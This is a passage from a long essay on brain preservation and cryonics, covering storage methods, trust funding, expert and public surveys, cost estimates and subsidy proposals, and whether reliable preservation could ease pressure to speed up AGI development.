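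A whole body is more likely to crack. After vitrification, different tissues shrink at different rates as they cool to −196°C, and the stress can fracture organs and perhaps the brain. Storage at around −140°C should reduce the cracking. Alcor received a storage unit of this kind for 14 heads in 2008. Tomorrow Bio's Swiss partner received the first one large enough for whole bodies in August 2026 and was still testing it in September. These units rely on sensors and electronics and need more frequent refilling, so they lack some of the simplicity that makes ordinary nitrogen storage reliable.

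Fixed brains don't need to be kept as cold as vitrified ones. Sparks stores them in preservative fluid at refrigerator temperature. It charges an extra $8,000 for storage in liquid nitrogen, which it thinks is probably slightly worse because of cracking. A power cut would be less dangerous for a fixed brain than for a vitrified one, because fixed tissue doesn't rot when it warms up, but someone still has to be paid to look after it.

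### Money for long-term care

After Chatsworth, the obvious lesson was to collect the money for storage in advance. Alcor puts a significant part of each patient's payment into care trusts, invests it and pays for storage from the income. It also hopes to build up enough capital to fund revival. The essay on Alcor's finances gives the basic formula:

capital needed = yearly cost of storage ÷ yearly return after inflation

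A small error in the expected return can leave a trust far short. Storing someone for $1,000 a year requires $50,000 if the investments earn 2 per cent above inflation, but $100,000 if they earn only 1 per cent.

Alcor's main trust held $17.3 million in its 2022 accounts. *A Mathematical Model of Alcor’s Economic Survival* divides this among 248 patients, which gives about $70,000 each. That patient count may be too high for 2022, since Alcor had reported only 189 at the end of 2021. With 200 patients, the trust would have held nearly $87,000 for each. A 2 per cent return on these amounts would pay for $1,400 to $1,700 of care per patient each year without reducing the capital.

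According to the newsletter that Fight Aging! quotes, Alcor's trust is "very healthy", but funding for operations and administration has historically lagged. Alcor had one of its best fundraising years in 2025 and wants to build an endowment for these costs too. If operating money runs short, the trust still protects people already in storage, but living members depend on that money to pay for the team that has to come when they die.

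Nectome plans to copy Alcor's approach. For each person it preserves, it intends to set aside enough to cover 100 years of storage at current costs, put the money into something like index funds, and spend 1 per cent of it a year. If the investments only kept up with inflation, the money would last a century. Song also wants the fund to be attractive enough that another organisation would take over the patients if Nectome failed.

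In spring 2026 this was still a plan. Nectome had not set up the non-profit that would manage storage, and it had no endowment because no customers had been preserved. The first few customers would bring in little money to cover the cost of a building and staff, so their safety could depend on many more people signing up after them.

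## What neuroscientists, doctors and the public think

Nobody has revived a preserved person, so any estimate of the chance of revival depends partly on expert opinion. Zeleznikow-Johnston bases his argument that preservation could weaken the case for hurrying on two surveys he helped run, one of neuroscientists and one of doctors. Two more surveys asked the public in the United States and Switzerland what they thought of preservation and whether they wanted it. Emil Kendziorra, the chief executive of Tomorrow Bio, is an author of all four.

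### Neuroscientists

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey emailed to two groups of scientists between August and October 2024. The smaller group had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The larger group had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The researchers offered gift cards worth $75 to the engram specialists and $20 to the others. Replies came from 33 of the 273 specialists (12.1 per cent) and 279 of the 3,830 conference scientists (7.3 per cent). About three-quarters of the 312 who started the survey finished it.

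These response rates are low, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so preservation enthusiasts had no special reason to reply. A bigger concern is that about nine in ten respondents came from the conference list, and other kinds of neuroscientist might have answered differently.

The main question concerned ASC, the method that won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes. The researchers asked respondents to imagine that ASC had worked well on a laboratory animal and that the brain could be stored indefinitely. Respondents then estimated the probability that the brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median estimate was 41 per cent.

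The answers behind that median clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. If this were the only doubt about preservation, the best launch delay in the earlier example with a 20 per cent initial risk would be 1.6 years for someone in the sceptical cluster and about 16 years for someone in the optimistic one. A protection level of 40 per cent gives 5.4 years, which matches neither group's best delay.

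The two groups seem to disagree more about whether anyone could read memories from a brain that has stopped working than about where memories are stored. Of all respondents, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between nerve cells and the strength of those connections. But only 45.6 per cent thought that a complete snapshot of the brain's structure, including its molecules, would be enough to read even one specific memory, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. The most common reason for doubt was that reading a memory would also require recordings of brain activity. The Transmitter likewise describes a "conceptual chasm" between research on the molecular changes that make memories last and research on how the brain represents information.

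Andrew McKenzie, who co-wrote the survey, thinks the doubters are very probably wrong. In *How likely is brain preservation to work?*, he argues that memories that survive cardiac arrest must be stored in the brain's structure, and that scientists could learn how structure produces activity by studying other brains. He accepts that fixation might alter some of the molecules that matter, but expects brains to store information redundantly enough for it to survive.

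Respondents also estimated the chance of building a whole brain emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 per cent if scientists had a full structural map of the animal's brain but recordings only from other members of its species. With recordings from the animal's own brain cells, the median rose to 62 per cent. A human patient would need recordings from cells throughout the brain before death, which nobody can make today.

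Emulation scored almost the same as decoding "at least some" memories, which is odd because emulation should need far more information. Respondents may have believed that structure is enough for both tasks or for neither. They may also have found it hard to give precise numbers for such unfamiliar questions. Some who agreed that connections store memories commented that this was "wild speculation" or could "go either way".

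The engram specialists gave a lower median estimate for decoding memories than the conference scientists, 30 per cent compared with 50. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 25 specialists finished the survey, so it could easily be real. Across the whole sample, people who rated themselves more expert on memory did not give noticeably different answers. They tended to assume their colleagues agreed with them, whichever answer they gave.

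The median respondent gave even odds of emulating a nematode worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The human date is imprecise because the possible answers jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200.

These forecasts date from autumn 2024, and AI has advanced a lot since then. They also matter less if superintelligence would do the research, because the date of the first human emulation would then depend mainly on when the superintelligence was launched. Someone who expects revival to come from ordinary science should take them more seriously, since a person preserved today might have to be stored for a century.

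### Doctors

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed American doctors in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform that checks its members' medical registration. They paid primary care doctors $28 and other specialists $43, and kept 334 responses. The invitation's title mentioned "preservation procedures post declaration of death", so doctors with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to take part. The survey also closed within four days, once it had enough doctors, so it favoured those who responded quickly.

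The doctors considered the ideal case described earlier, in which a team preserves an elderly patient within minutes and tests then show that the brain and its important molecules are intact. They estimated the probability that a "significant amount" of the information behind the patient's memory and personality had survived, so that revival might be technologically possible "even in the distant future". The median estimate was 25.5 per cent.

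This is only the chance that a nearly perfect specimen would still contain the person. It is not the chance for a real patient, because the question ruled out a late team, blocked blood vessels and a botched operation.

The researchers also asked how plausible it was that preservation could allow some form of revival. Among doctors, 27.9 per cent chose "somewhat" or "very" plausible, 47.0 per cent chose "somewhat" or "very" implausible, and the rest were neutral. A doctor can consistently call revival implausible and still give it a 10 or 20 per cent chance, so finding that a quarter of doctors consider revival plausible is different from finding that doctors give it a 25 per cent chance.

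Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* gives neurosurgeons a median estimate of 72 per cent, but the published paper reports medians of roughly 20 to 30 per cent for all specialties. The paper also says the groups were too small to reveal subtle differences between them.

In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston compares the doctors' estimate with treatments that medicine already accepts. He notes that about 22 per cent of people who receive CPR outside hospital survive long enough to be admitted. He concedes that the comparison is "a bit apples-to-oranges". The difference is important because the CPR figure comes from counting survivors, while the doctors' 25.5 per cent is a guess about something that has never happened.

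The doctors were more supportive of practical help. Most (70.7 per cent) said doctors should probably or definitely be allowed to prescribe heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to a patient close to death who wanted preservation, and 11.7 per cent were opposed. They were more divided about starting preservation before the heart stopped in patients who had chosen medical aid in dying. Once the patient had lost consciousness, 44.3 per cent would allow a team to begin, and 28.8 per cent would not.

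These questions were only about what should be allowed. A doctor may believe colleagues should be free to prescribe heparin for this purpose and still refuse to do it personally, so the survey doesn't show how hard it would be for a patient to find a willing doctor.

### How the surveys may have raised the figures

The three researchers who conducted the expert surveys all work in preservation or promote it. Kendziorra runs Tomorrow Bio and owns shares in it, McKenzie works for Sparks Brain Preservation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston advises the Brain Preservation Foundation. He writes that he is "not a dispassionate scientist" on this subject and that the doctors' answers were the kind he had hoped for. But the researchers published the questions and raw responses from the doctors' survey, and Zeleznikow-Johnston invites sceptics to repeat the study.

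The paper on doctors argues that a tendency to agree with the questioner cannot have dominated the answers, since the estimate was fairly low and many doctors opposed some of the proposals. That is reasonable, but the estimate could still be too high, and a more neutral survey might have produced 10 or 15 per cent.

The wording made it easier to give a high number. The neuroscientists had to consider only whether someone could "theoretically" recover "at least some" memories. The doctors considered a patient already described as "successfully preserved", and they could allow unlimited time for the technology to arrive. If the researchers had asked how likely a patient was to wake up with most of their memories, the answers would probably have been lower. In the heparin question, the researchers also told doctors that such drugs substantially reduce the clotting problem before asking for their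 opinion.

Some later summaries go beyond what the neuroscientists said. The paper on doctors describes their result as a 40 per cent chance of preserving "an individual's brain" well enough for at least one method of revival. The neuroscientists had answered questions about laboratory animals, and nobody had asked them whether an emulation would be conscious or the same individual.

Doctors who knew more about preservation gave somewhat higher estimates. Advocates could take this as a sign that opinion will improve as knowledge spreads, but it could equally mean that people who like the idea are the ones who read about it. The survey results fit both explanations.

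### The public

Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, recruited people in July 2020 through advertisements on Craigslist, a classified ads website, and offered them a chance to win a $100 gift card. The 1,478 people whose responses they kept were younger and poorer than the US population. Their median age was 33, and 32 per cent earned less than $20,000 a year, about twice the national share. The advertisement mentioned "brain freezing", so it may also have attracted people who were already curious about the subject.

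The Swiss sample was better balanced but much smaller. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 249 adults who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. A paid recruitment service found the participants in March and April 2025. The survey was only in German and English, which probably left out many French and Italian speakers. With a sample this size, a result of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about five points either way.

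Participants in both countries read almost the same introduction. It described an ideal case in which a team starts work the moment the heart stops, and suggested that a well-preserved brain might hold enough information to restore consciousness. It called the practice experimental but gave no price and did not state directly that nobody had been revived.

About a fifth of people in each survey were interested. In the United States, 20 per cent said they had not signed up but were interested, while 47 per cent had never thought about it. In Switzerland, 20.1 per cent were either interested or already signed up. Enthusiasm varied widely across the American survey's other questions, with 48 per cent calling preservation exciting and planning to look into it, 39 per cent wanting to talk to a provider, and 6 per cent saying they intended to be preserved.

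Expectations of success differed much more between the countries. Among the Americans, 44 per cent selected the statement that there is "a good chance" of preservation working, compared with 15.7 per cent of the Swiss. In both countries, people who expected it to work were more interested, but the Swiss were as interested overall as the Americans despite being more sceptical. Some people may therefore want preservation even though they think it will probably fail, as Ettinger's bet would suggest.

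An older British poll by an outside company, YouGov, found less enthusiasm. In it, 13 per cent of people said they would accept preservation if money were no object. Seventy per cent thought nobody frozen so far would ever be revived, and 14 per cent were confident that at least some would be.

In the British poll, interest fell steeply with age, from 25 per cent among people aged 18 to 24 to 4 per cent among those 65 and over. Most people who die in rich countries are old, so the share of dying people who want preservation could be much smaller than the share of the whole population. However, the Swiss survey found no notable link between age and openness to preservation. The American survey offers little evidence about older people because only about 2 per cent of its respondents were over 64.

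Fear of death was also a poor predictor of interest in preservation. The two had no significant connection in the United States and only a weak one in Switzerland. People who want AGI soon because they fear dying may therefore be only slightly more interested in preservation than anyone else, or no more interested.

### Cost and other reasons for refusing

Neither public survey asked how much people would pay. The closest evidence is that 37 per cent of the Americans said they would be significantly more likely to sign up if it cost the same as cremation, which Gillett and colleagues put at about $4,500. In the American survey, 40 per cent guessed that the price was less than $25,000, below the usual range at the time. Only 3.6 per cent of the Swiss picked the correct range of $180,000 to $220,000. Some of the people who said they were interested therefore had in mind a much cheaper service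 than the one on offer.

Americans most often said they hadn't signed up because they had never thought about it (49 per cent). They also said that it was too expensive (39 per cent), that it was too complicated or they didn't know how (23 per cent), or that they could do it later (18 per cent). Few mentioned distrust of the providers (7 per cent) or social stigma (5 per cent). The Swiss researchers did not report why respondents refused.

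When asked what worried them about preservation, 45 per cent of the Americans chose waking up without the people they loved, and 32 per cent chose the low chance of success. 44 per cent said they would be significantly more likely to sign up if they could set the conditions for their revival. Better science would not remove the fear of waking up without loved ones or in a bad situation. A short wait before revival would help with the first fear, and legal protection for preserved people might help with the second.

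### Saying yes and signing up

If 6 per cent of Americans really intended to be preserved, that would be about 20 million people. Gillett and colleagues counted around 3,100 people with arrangements in place, and calculated that about one in 6,800 of those who might intend to be preserved had arranged it.

Even the apparently firm answers in their survey are hard to believe. Of the 6 per cent who intended to be preserved, 81 per cent had taken no steps towards it. The rest amount to about 17 people, or roughly one respondent in 90. At the national sign-up rate, the sample would most likely have included nobody with a contract. The survey counted telling one's family as a formal step, which may explain the difference. Signing a contract is also much harder than ticking a box, because it requires money, paperwork and a conversation with relatives about dying.

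More publicity alone would probably not close the gap, since 75 per cent of the American respondents had already heard of preservation. McKenzie estimates that the field has been growing by 8 or 9 per cent a year. At that rate, sign-ups would take around 120 years to grow from about one person in 1.8 million today to 1 per cent of the world's population.

### From survey answers to a protection level

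To turn the expert estimates into a protection level, q, we also need to know how often preservation in practice comes close to the ideal. The best available opinions on this come from people in the field. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 of the 46 people it invited, all of whom had worked in preservation. Respondents imagined that they, or someone they knew who had signed up for preservation, would die within a month, and estimated the chance that each possible problem would by itself destroy the information needed for revival.

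On average they put the chance of dying too far from the provider at 36 per cent, of a badly performed procedure at 35 per cent, of nobody noticing the death in time at 34 per cent and of the organisation failing during storage at 33 per cent. They gave a 38 per cent chance that even an ideal procedure would be inadequate. They were therefore more confident in ideal preservation than the neuroscientists or doctors, although the questions differed. One would expect this if the people who choose to work in preservation are those who believe in it.

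McKenzie and colleagues warn against multiplying these figures because the problems are related. For example, if revival turns out to be easy, a late or clumsy procedure will do less harm. McKenzie adds in an essay that if ideal preservation works, evidence for it will accumulate and the field will grow, which should lead to better teams and stronger organisations. These improvements could help someone who dies in 20 years but will come too late for anyone who dies this winter.

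The practitioners also estimated a 32 per cent chance of human extinction while people are in storage. That figure should not be included in q, because the launch model already accounts for the risk of catastrophe separately.

A simple calculation needs only three numbers:

q = technical success × real-world quality × uptake

Technical success is the chance that an ideally preserved person could be revived. The expert surveys suggest 25 or 40 per cent. Real-world quality is the share of cases that come close to that ideal. Half would be a generous estimate, given the practitioners' answers, and one in five matches the earlier example of how often a team might arrive within minutes. Uptake is the share of dying people who are preserved.

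| Who receives preservation | 25% technical success, half of cases good | 40% technical success, half of cases good | 25% technical success, one in five good | 40% technical success, one in five good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with a contract | 12.5% | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| The 20% who express interest | 2.5% | 4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| The 6% who say they intend to | 0.75% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| The share now signed up worldwide | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 36 million | 1 in 23 million |

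These figures count every poor case as a complete failure, which may be too pessimistic. They also leave out losses in storage and the chance that nobody will want to revive the person, so they may be too optimistic.

For a person with a contract, these protection levels matter a little. In the 20 per cent example, they lengthen the best delay from eight months to between 13 months and 2.6 years. For someone who cares about all existing people, the survey results make little difference, even if taken at face value. If everyone who expressed interest were preserved and the more generous estimates were correct, the best delay would be about a year.

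Uptake has by far the most room to grow. Raising technical success from 25 per cent to certainty would multiply q by four, while raising uptake from today's level to the 20 per cent who say they are interested would multiply q by about 360,000. That increase may still require better science, since people in both countries were more interested if they thought preservation would work. But the surveys suggest that price, delay and not having thought about it also keep people from signing up, and a successful experiment on pigs would not remove those obstacles.

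### Views on the pace of AI

None of these surveys asked whether reliable preservation would change how quickly people wanted AI to develop, and no published survey appears to have done so. McKenzie and colleagues come closest in the practitioner study, where they suggest that wider use of preservation could ease the pressure some people feel to develop advanced AI before they die of old age. They did not put this idea to their 22 respondents.

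Interest in preservation is weak evidence that people would accept a later arrival of AGI, since someone can want both preservation and AGI soon. Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by telling half of a random sample that a dependable form of preservation was available to them and their families, then asking everyone how much risk of catastrophe they would accept in return for earlier cures. If both halves gave the same answer, better preservation would be unlikely to change public opinion about the pace of AI.

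## Proposals to pay for preservation, and what they would cost

An experiment like that would be cheap, but most dying people worldwide could not afford preservation at today's prices. Writers who want someone else to pay have proposed research into whether preservation works, subsidies for people who choose it, and its inclusion in publicly funded end-of-life care, though few of them have the AI race in mind.

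### Research, subsidies and public care

Zeleznikow-Johnston wants more money spent first on researching whether preservation can do what its supporters hope and, if it can, on making it cheap and easy to get. He thinks a "negligible fraction" of the investment going into Anthropic and OpenAI could help to "put the brakes on the AI race".

Andrew McKenzie wants similar spending for a different reason. He wrote *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death* in 2022 for people who try to do as much good as possible with each dollar. He argues there that involuntary death is among the great harms of life and that donors could prevent some of it. He mentions AI both as a tool that may one day help to read damaged brains and as a danger that humanity would first have to survive, but his case for funding doesn't depend on slowing AI down. He estimated that at most ten people in the world worked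 full-time on research into preserving the brain's structure for this purpose. Two senior scientists with long experience of applying for grants told him there was effectively no chance of a government agency funding such work soon, so it would depend on private donors.

Research would cost far less than preserving people. A $100 million programme would be about 180 times the investment in Nectome that Critch recommended. It could pay for the tests described earlier, such as tracing glowing nerve cells in mice or reading a learned fear from a fixed brain. A bad result would also be useful because it would stop donors from paying for a procedure that doesn't work.

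Proposals for subsidies within cryonics have been modest. An article in Cryonics magazine (2014) argued that Alcor should offer a very cheap option for people who are not wealthy, and Cryonics magazine (2015) suggested that employers could offer cryonics as a staff benefit. There is also an economic argument for subsidising early customers. A commenter under McKenzie's post pointed out that providers have high fixed costs spread over few customers, so more customers would lower the price and might improve the odds of success.

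The philosopher Tena Thau goes much further in *Cryonics for all?* (2020). Other philosophers had argued that signing up is a rational choice for anyone who can afford it. Thau asks why cryonics should be limited to those people, and whether governments should pay for it, encourage it or even require it. The argument starts from the principle of beneficence, which holds that we should do good for others. Thau considers objections based on cost and the effect on population, and finds neither decisive.

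In a short story set in 2030, Ken Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation imagines preservation as ordinary medicine. A patient with early Alzheimer's disease learns that ASC has become a legal form of euthanasia and sets a date two years away, before the worst of the decline. Patients could then be preserved before dementia destroyed their brains, but the law would have to let doctors end the lives of people who might otherwise live for many more years.

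### Working out the bill

At the $45,000 that Sparks charges to preserve a brain, preserving all 60 million people who die in a year would cost $2.7 trillion. The total changes enormously with the method and with the number of people who want it:

| Cost per person | Everyone who dies | 10% of them | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 (Nectome's full price) | $15 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $150 billion |
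| $45,000 (Sparks, brain only) | $2.7 trillion | $270 billion | $27 billion |
| $10,000 (simple fixation, high estimate) | $600 billion | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| $3,000 (simple fixation, low estimate) | $180 billion | $18 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $1,500 (McKenzie's lowest estimate) | $90 billion | $9 billion | $900 million |

For comparison, Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, reported capital spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that total up to $740 billion for the year, though not all of it is for AI. Preserving everyone at Sparks's price would cost more than three and a half times that much. Preserving 1 per cent of the dying would cost as much as the four companies spend in 13 days, and the $100 million research programme as much as they spend in 70 minutes.

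If a "negligible fraction" means a thousandth of that spending, it comes to $740 million a year. That would pay to preserve about 16,000 people at Sparks's price, or nearly half a million at $1,500 each.

McKenzie's low estimates assume that technicians remove the brain, place it in fixative and then store it in preservative liquid. In 2022 a provider in Oregon charged $1,000 for this storage, and he expected a local funeral director's or pathologist's fees to bring the total to between $3,000 and $10,000. An average American funeral cost about $7,000, so preservation might add little to what some families would spend anyway. By 2024 he had lowered his estimate to $1,000 for removing and fixing the brain, $300 for storage and $200 to invest towards the cost of revival.

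Immersing a brain in fixative is cheap, but the fixative soaks in from the outside, so the deepest parts have the longest time to decay. Brain banks have kept thousands of brains in liquid for decades, and McKenzie cites studies that found well-preserved cells after 50 years and fine detail after about 80. But recognisable cells are much easier to preserve than traceable connections. One commenter under his post warned that at room temperature the fats in cell membranes slowly drift and could obscure the synapses. The commenter suggested that storage at about −20°C might prevent this, which would still be far cheaper than −135°C.

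Storage in liquid nitrogen could also become cheap on a large scale. Doubling a tank's dimensions gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface through which heat can leak in. *Cryonics Wants To Be Big* adds that nitrogen costs less than a tenth as much when bought by the tanker-load, and that bulk buying had cut the Cryonics Institute's costs to $100 per patient a year in its newer tanks. At a 2 per cent return above inflation, $5,000 would cover that permanently. Alcor's *How to Cryopreserve Everyone* proposes using the kind of giant tank in which the gas industry stores liquefied natural gas at −162°C. It estimates these would cost tens of dollars per person to build and $1 or less per person a year to run.

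Staff cost more than storage tanks, because a team has to reach the patient quickly and at present may wait two or three days at one bedside. *The cost of universal cryonics* estimates that a mass service would cut transport costs by 75 per cent, with the largest savings coming from labour, since a team on permanent call would not have to wait with each patient. But it notes that Alcor was paying a half to a third of normal wages and relying heavily on volunteers, which a service for millions of people could not do.

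Another writer on cryonics thought mass adoption would make it more expensive. The writer believed that because people in storage are helpless, the buildings would need engineering as careful as that of a nuclear power station, and that the public would not accept keeping everyone in four or five huge sites. The writer guessed that a mature service would cost $500,000 to $750,000 a person. Preserving everyone would then cost at least $30 trillion a year, about the size of the US economy.

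Even the cheaper programmes would move the best launch date very little unless uptake were high. In the example with a 20 per cent initial risk, the best delay for existing people as a whole is eight months without preservation. If each preserved person had a 12.5 per cent chance of revival, as in one of the last section's estimates, preserving 1 per cent of the dying would lengthen that delay by about four days, and preserving 10 per cent would lengthen it by five weeks. Preserving everyone who dies would lengthen it to 1.8 years. The $1,500 method would probably have a smaller effect, because few of those brains would receive fixative within minutes.

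### Better uses for the money

McKenzie makes his case to donors by comparing preservation with malaria nets. He estimated that $3,500 spent on nets buys 35 years of healthy life, at $100 a year. If preservation costs $10,000 and a revived person lives 10,000 good years, each year costs $1. Preservation would therefore match the nets' cost per year even if it had only a 1 per cent chance of working.

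This comparison includes the long future a revived person might have but leaves out the same future for a child saved by a net. If superintelligence soon makes very long lives possible, a child who survives malaria will probably live to see it and could also live for thousands of years. The fair comparison for anyone who expects AGI soon is the cost of getting one more person to a successful launch. For nets, that is about $3,500. For preservation, it is the price per person divided by the chance of revival. With a 12.5 per cent chance, that is $12,000 if preservation costs $1,500, and $360,000 at Sparks's price. Nets are better value unless preservation becomes both very cheap and fairly reliable. At $1,500, preservation would need to work about 43 per cent of the time to match nets.

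Some people object that preservation adds no good lives, because a future society with limited resources might revive a stored person instead of creating a new one. McKenzie replies that people are not interchangeable, because involuntary death causes fear beforehand and grief afterwards. Anyone who holds the person-affecting view will agree that a new person is no substitute for the one who died. People with this view also find the case for reaching AGI quickly most persuasive, so the case for funding preservation is strongest for the donors who have the most reason to want AGI soon.

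Research on preventing extinction may be a better use of money than preservation, even if one counts only people alive today. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant supposed that $100 million to $1 billion could lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average, at $125 to $1,250 each. Another participant broadly agreed that this would be a better use of extra money than preservation, judged by preservation's direct effects. If preservation gave a 12.5 per cent chance of revival, its price would have to fall to about $156 per person to match even the higher figure.

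The forum figures could easily be wrong, since nobody can measure a change of 0.01 points in the risk of extinction. The participant who gave them added that nearly everyone now alive would still die under some ways of preventing extinction, such as refuges for a small group of survivors. The comparison is fairest for work on AI, where the people saved would have the same long lives that preserved people hope for.

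Zeleznikow-Johnston could answer that he wants preservation partly to reduce the risk of extinction, so its effect on the launch date should count too. In the 20 per cent example, preserving a tenth of the dying would lower the risk at the best launch date by about 0.2 percentage points. At the forum's prices, that reduction is worth $2 billion to $20 billion. McKenzie's cheapest method could be competitive, at $9 billion a year for that many people, but Sparks's would not be, at $270 billion. This assumes that whoever controls the launch waits until exactly the best date in the model. If they ignored preservation when choosing the date, it would not reduce the risk of extinction.

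In a forum debate about the pace of AI, one participant was more hopeful, guessing that ultra-cheap cryonics might bring the cost of saving one more life down to about a twentieth of what it is with the best current methods. Paying for cryonics might then save more people than speeding up AI, even on views that strongly favour speed. The participant did not think cryonics changed the overall judgement about pace very much.

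If the comparison is with the best global health charities, that guess requires prices far below any in the table. McKenzie took the charities' cost as about $3,000 a life in 2024. A twentieth of that is $150, so even a perfectly reliable procedure could cost no more than half of what McKenzie allows for storage alone. With a 25 per cent chance of revival, the price would have to be under $40. The target is easier to meet if the comparison is with the much larger sums that rich countries spend on their own citizens' health. In either case, faster AI has a financial advantage over preservation, because investors will fund it in the hope of a profit.

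### When preservation is free

A subsidy only helps people who would accept preservation if it cost less. One story used against subsidies is that the winner of a free Alcor membership never completed the sign-up. It comes from a forum comment about a lottery. The commenter cited the blog of cryonics veteran Mike Darwin from memory, without a link.

A giveaway in Alcor's records ended differently. In the early 1990s the science magazine *Omni* ran an essay contest with free cryopreservation as the prize. The winner was James Baglivo, aged 22, and Alcor bought a $120,000 life insurance policy for him, according to its *Case Report A-1624*. He took some time over the paperwork but completed it in January 1996. The forum comment may have been about another giveaway, since this one was an essay contest.

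Alcor's *A-1624, James Baglivo, Patient 140* also shows that the prize, a free policy, removed the obstacle of price but did not prevent poor preservation conditions. Baglivo had not answered any of Alcor's letters for ten years when he died of cardiac arrest in New Jersey in August 2015, aged 44. A nurse noticed his medical bracelet, and Alcor heard about the death some hours after his heart had stopped for the last time. It then had to persuade the medical examiner not to carry out an autopsy. There was no time to bring his whole body to Arizona, so a team flew out with portable equipment, treated his head with antifreeze and took it back on dry ice.

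Darwin writes on his blog, in *Three Strikes and You’re Out!*, that he offered to preserve the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl for free in 1978, and again in 2011 after the death of Pohl's friend Robert Ettinger. Pohl declined. He had known about cryonics for almost 50 years and had written a novel about it, so neither price nor ignorance can explain his refusal. In *Declining Immortality Twice* (2011), Pohl thanked Darwin and answered with John Dryden's verses on the Roman philosopher Lucretius, which argue that even if chance put all our atoms back together, "The new-made man would be another thing". Ettinger had understood that Pohl also feared being alone in the future.

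One acceptance and one refusal can't show how many people would say yes. Many people in the American survey said they hadn't signed up because of the expense, so a lower price would probably persuade some of them. McKenzie adds that a free service might look less like a scam. But Darwin, in *Would You Like Another Plate of This?*, ranks the lack of proof as a bigger obstacle than price, followed by disgust, ridicule and conflict within families. He points out that most patients with one kind of advanced head and neck cancer refuse an operation that saves about 5 per cent of those who have it, even though they will die without it. If people refuse a small but proven chance of survival because the treatment is so unpleasant, many will also refuse an unproven one that upsets their relatives.

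Charities could estimate the uptake of free preservation by offering it to a random sample of terminally ill people and recording how many accept. That would give a much better estimate than asking healthy people whether they are interested.

### Choosing for someone else

The $2.7 trillion cost includes preserving people who never said whether they wanted it, such as young children, people with advanced dementia and people who die suddenly. A government that preserved everyone would be accepting the risk of a bad revival on their behalf, while people who sign up for preservation choose that risk themselves.

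Paying only for people who ask avoids most of this problem, but far fewer people would be preserved. Thau is less worried about autonomy, and argues in *Cryonics for all?* that it supports even the policies that seem to violate it. This argument has some merit, since a preserved person who regrets it may be able to choose death later, while a cremated person can't choose to come back. But preserved people can make that choice only if those who revive them allow them to die. Thau thinks the most serious objection is that those who revive them might make them suffer.

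Subsidies could also pressure people who are able to choose. The best preservation currently depends on dying at a planned time. If a state paid for preservation and recommended an early, scheduled death, some patients might give up months with their families for a procedure that may not work. Paying the same amount for preservation after a natural death would reduce the pressure but not remove the advantage of dying at a planned time.

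### What the money would have to change

To affect the AI race, a subsidy might have to convince people that preservation works, make it a common choice, or answer the argument that delaying AGI abandons the dying. These goals need different amounts of time and money, which matters a great deal if AGI is only two or three years away.

Making preservation common would take the longest. Preserving even 1 per cent of the people who die would mean about 1,600 cases a day, while the whole field now handles a few dozen a year. Brain banks in many countries could begin simple fixation sooner than new teams could learn ASC, but simple fixation has the weakest case for preserving a person's memories. The number of contracts could grow faster than the number of cases, since a healthy person can sign one in a few weeks. A million new contracts would be visible to politicians and would give a million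 people some protection, but they would not help people already dying without one.

An open offer to pay for anyone who wants preservation might be enough to stop developers from arguing that the dying have no alternative to faster AI. The offer would cost money only when someone accepted it, so 6,000 people a year at $45,000 each would cost $270 million a year. Developers could still reply that most of the dying had refused preservation. One advocate of faster AI has already made a similar point in a forum debate, saying that it is unrealistic to expect everyone to sign up, and that growing old and ill would be terrible even for people who were later revived. The advocate would rather support both cryonics and faster AI.

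The strength of that answer depends on why people refuse preservation. If they don't want a longer life, their deaths are a poor reason to hurry AGI. But if they think it is hopeless, an open offer gives them nothing they value, and the case for speed is as strong as before.

Trying to change people's beliefs about preservation is therefore the most promising first step. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston, researchers trying to decode a memory from a preserved brain expect to succeed within five years. That may be too late if AGI arrives in three, although better AI tools could speed up the work. Studies that measure how accurately people can trace nerve fibres after different delays could probably finish sooner. A good result would not save anyone who died without a preservation team nearby, but it could raise the protection level of people who already have contracts and give others a reason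 to sign one. On a three-year timeline, $100 million of research would probably change more minds than $27 billion spent preserving people with methods that most doctors expect to fail.

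## Whether fear of death drives the race, and whether protection changes minds

Persuading people that preservation works would slow AI only if concern for those who would die before AI produces cures helps keep development fast. Some prominent advocates say it does. Others promise the same cures but still want to slow down, and the companies have reasons to hurry that are unrelated to death.

### What AI leaders say about the dying

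Marc Andreessen directly connects delay with death, writing that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) mentions car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as killers that AI could stop. Preservation would be a poor substitute in many of these cases, because people who die on a road or a battlefield usually die without warning and far from any preservation team. Most of the manifesto is about markets and growth, so Andreessen would have other reasons to want speed even if every dying person could be saved.

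Dario Amodei has a more personal reason to care when cures arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He says he feels the urgency personally, and his forecast for cures has not changed, but he still calls for AI companies to slow down.

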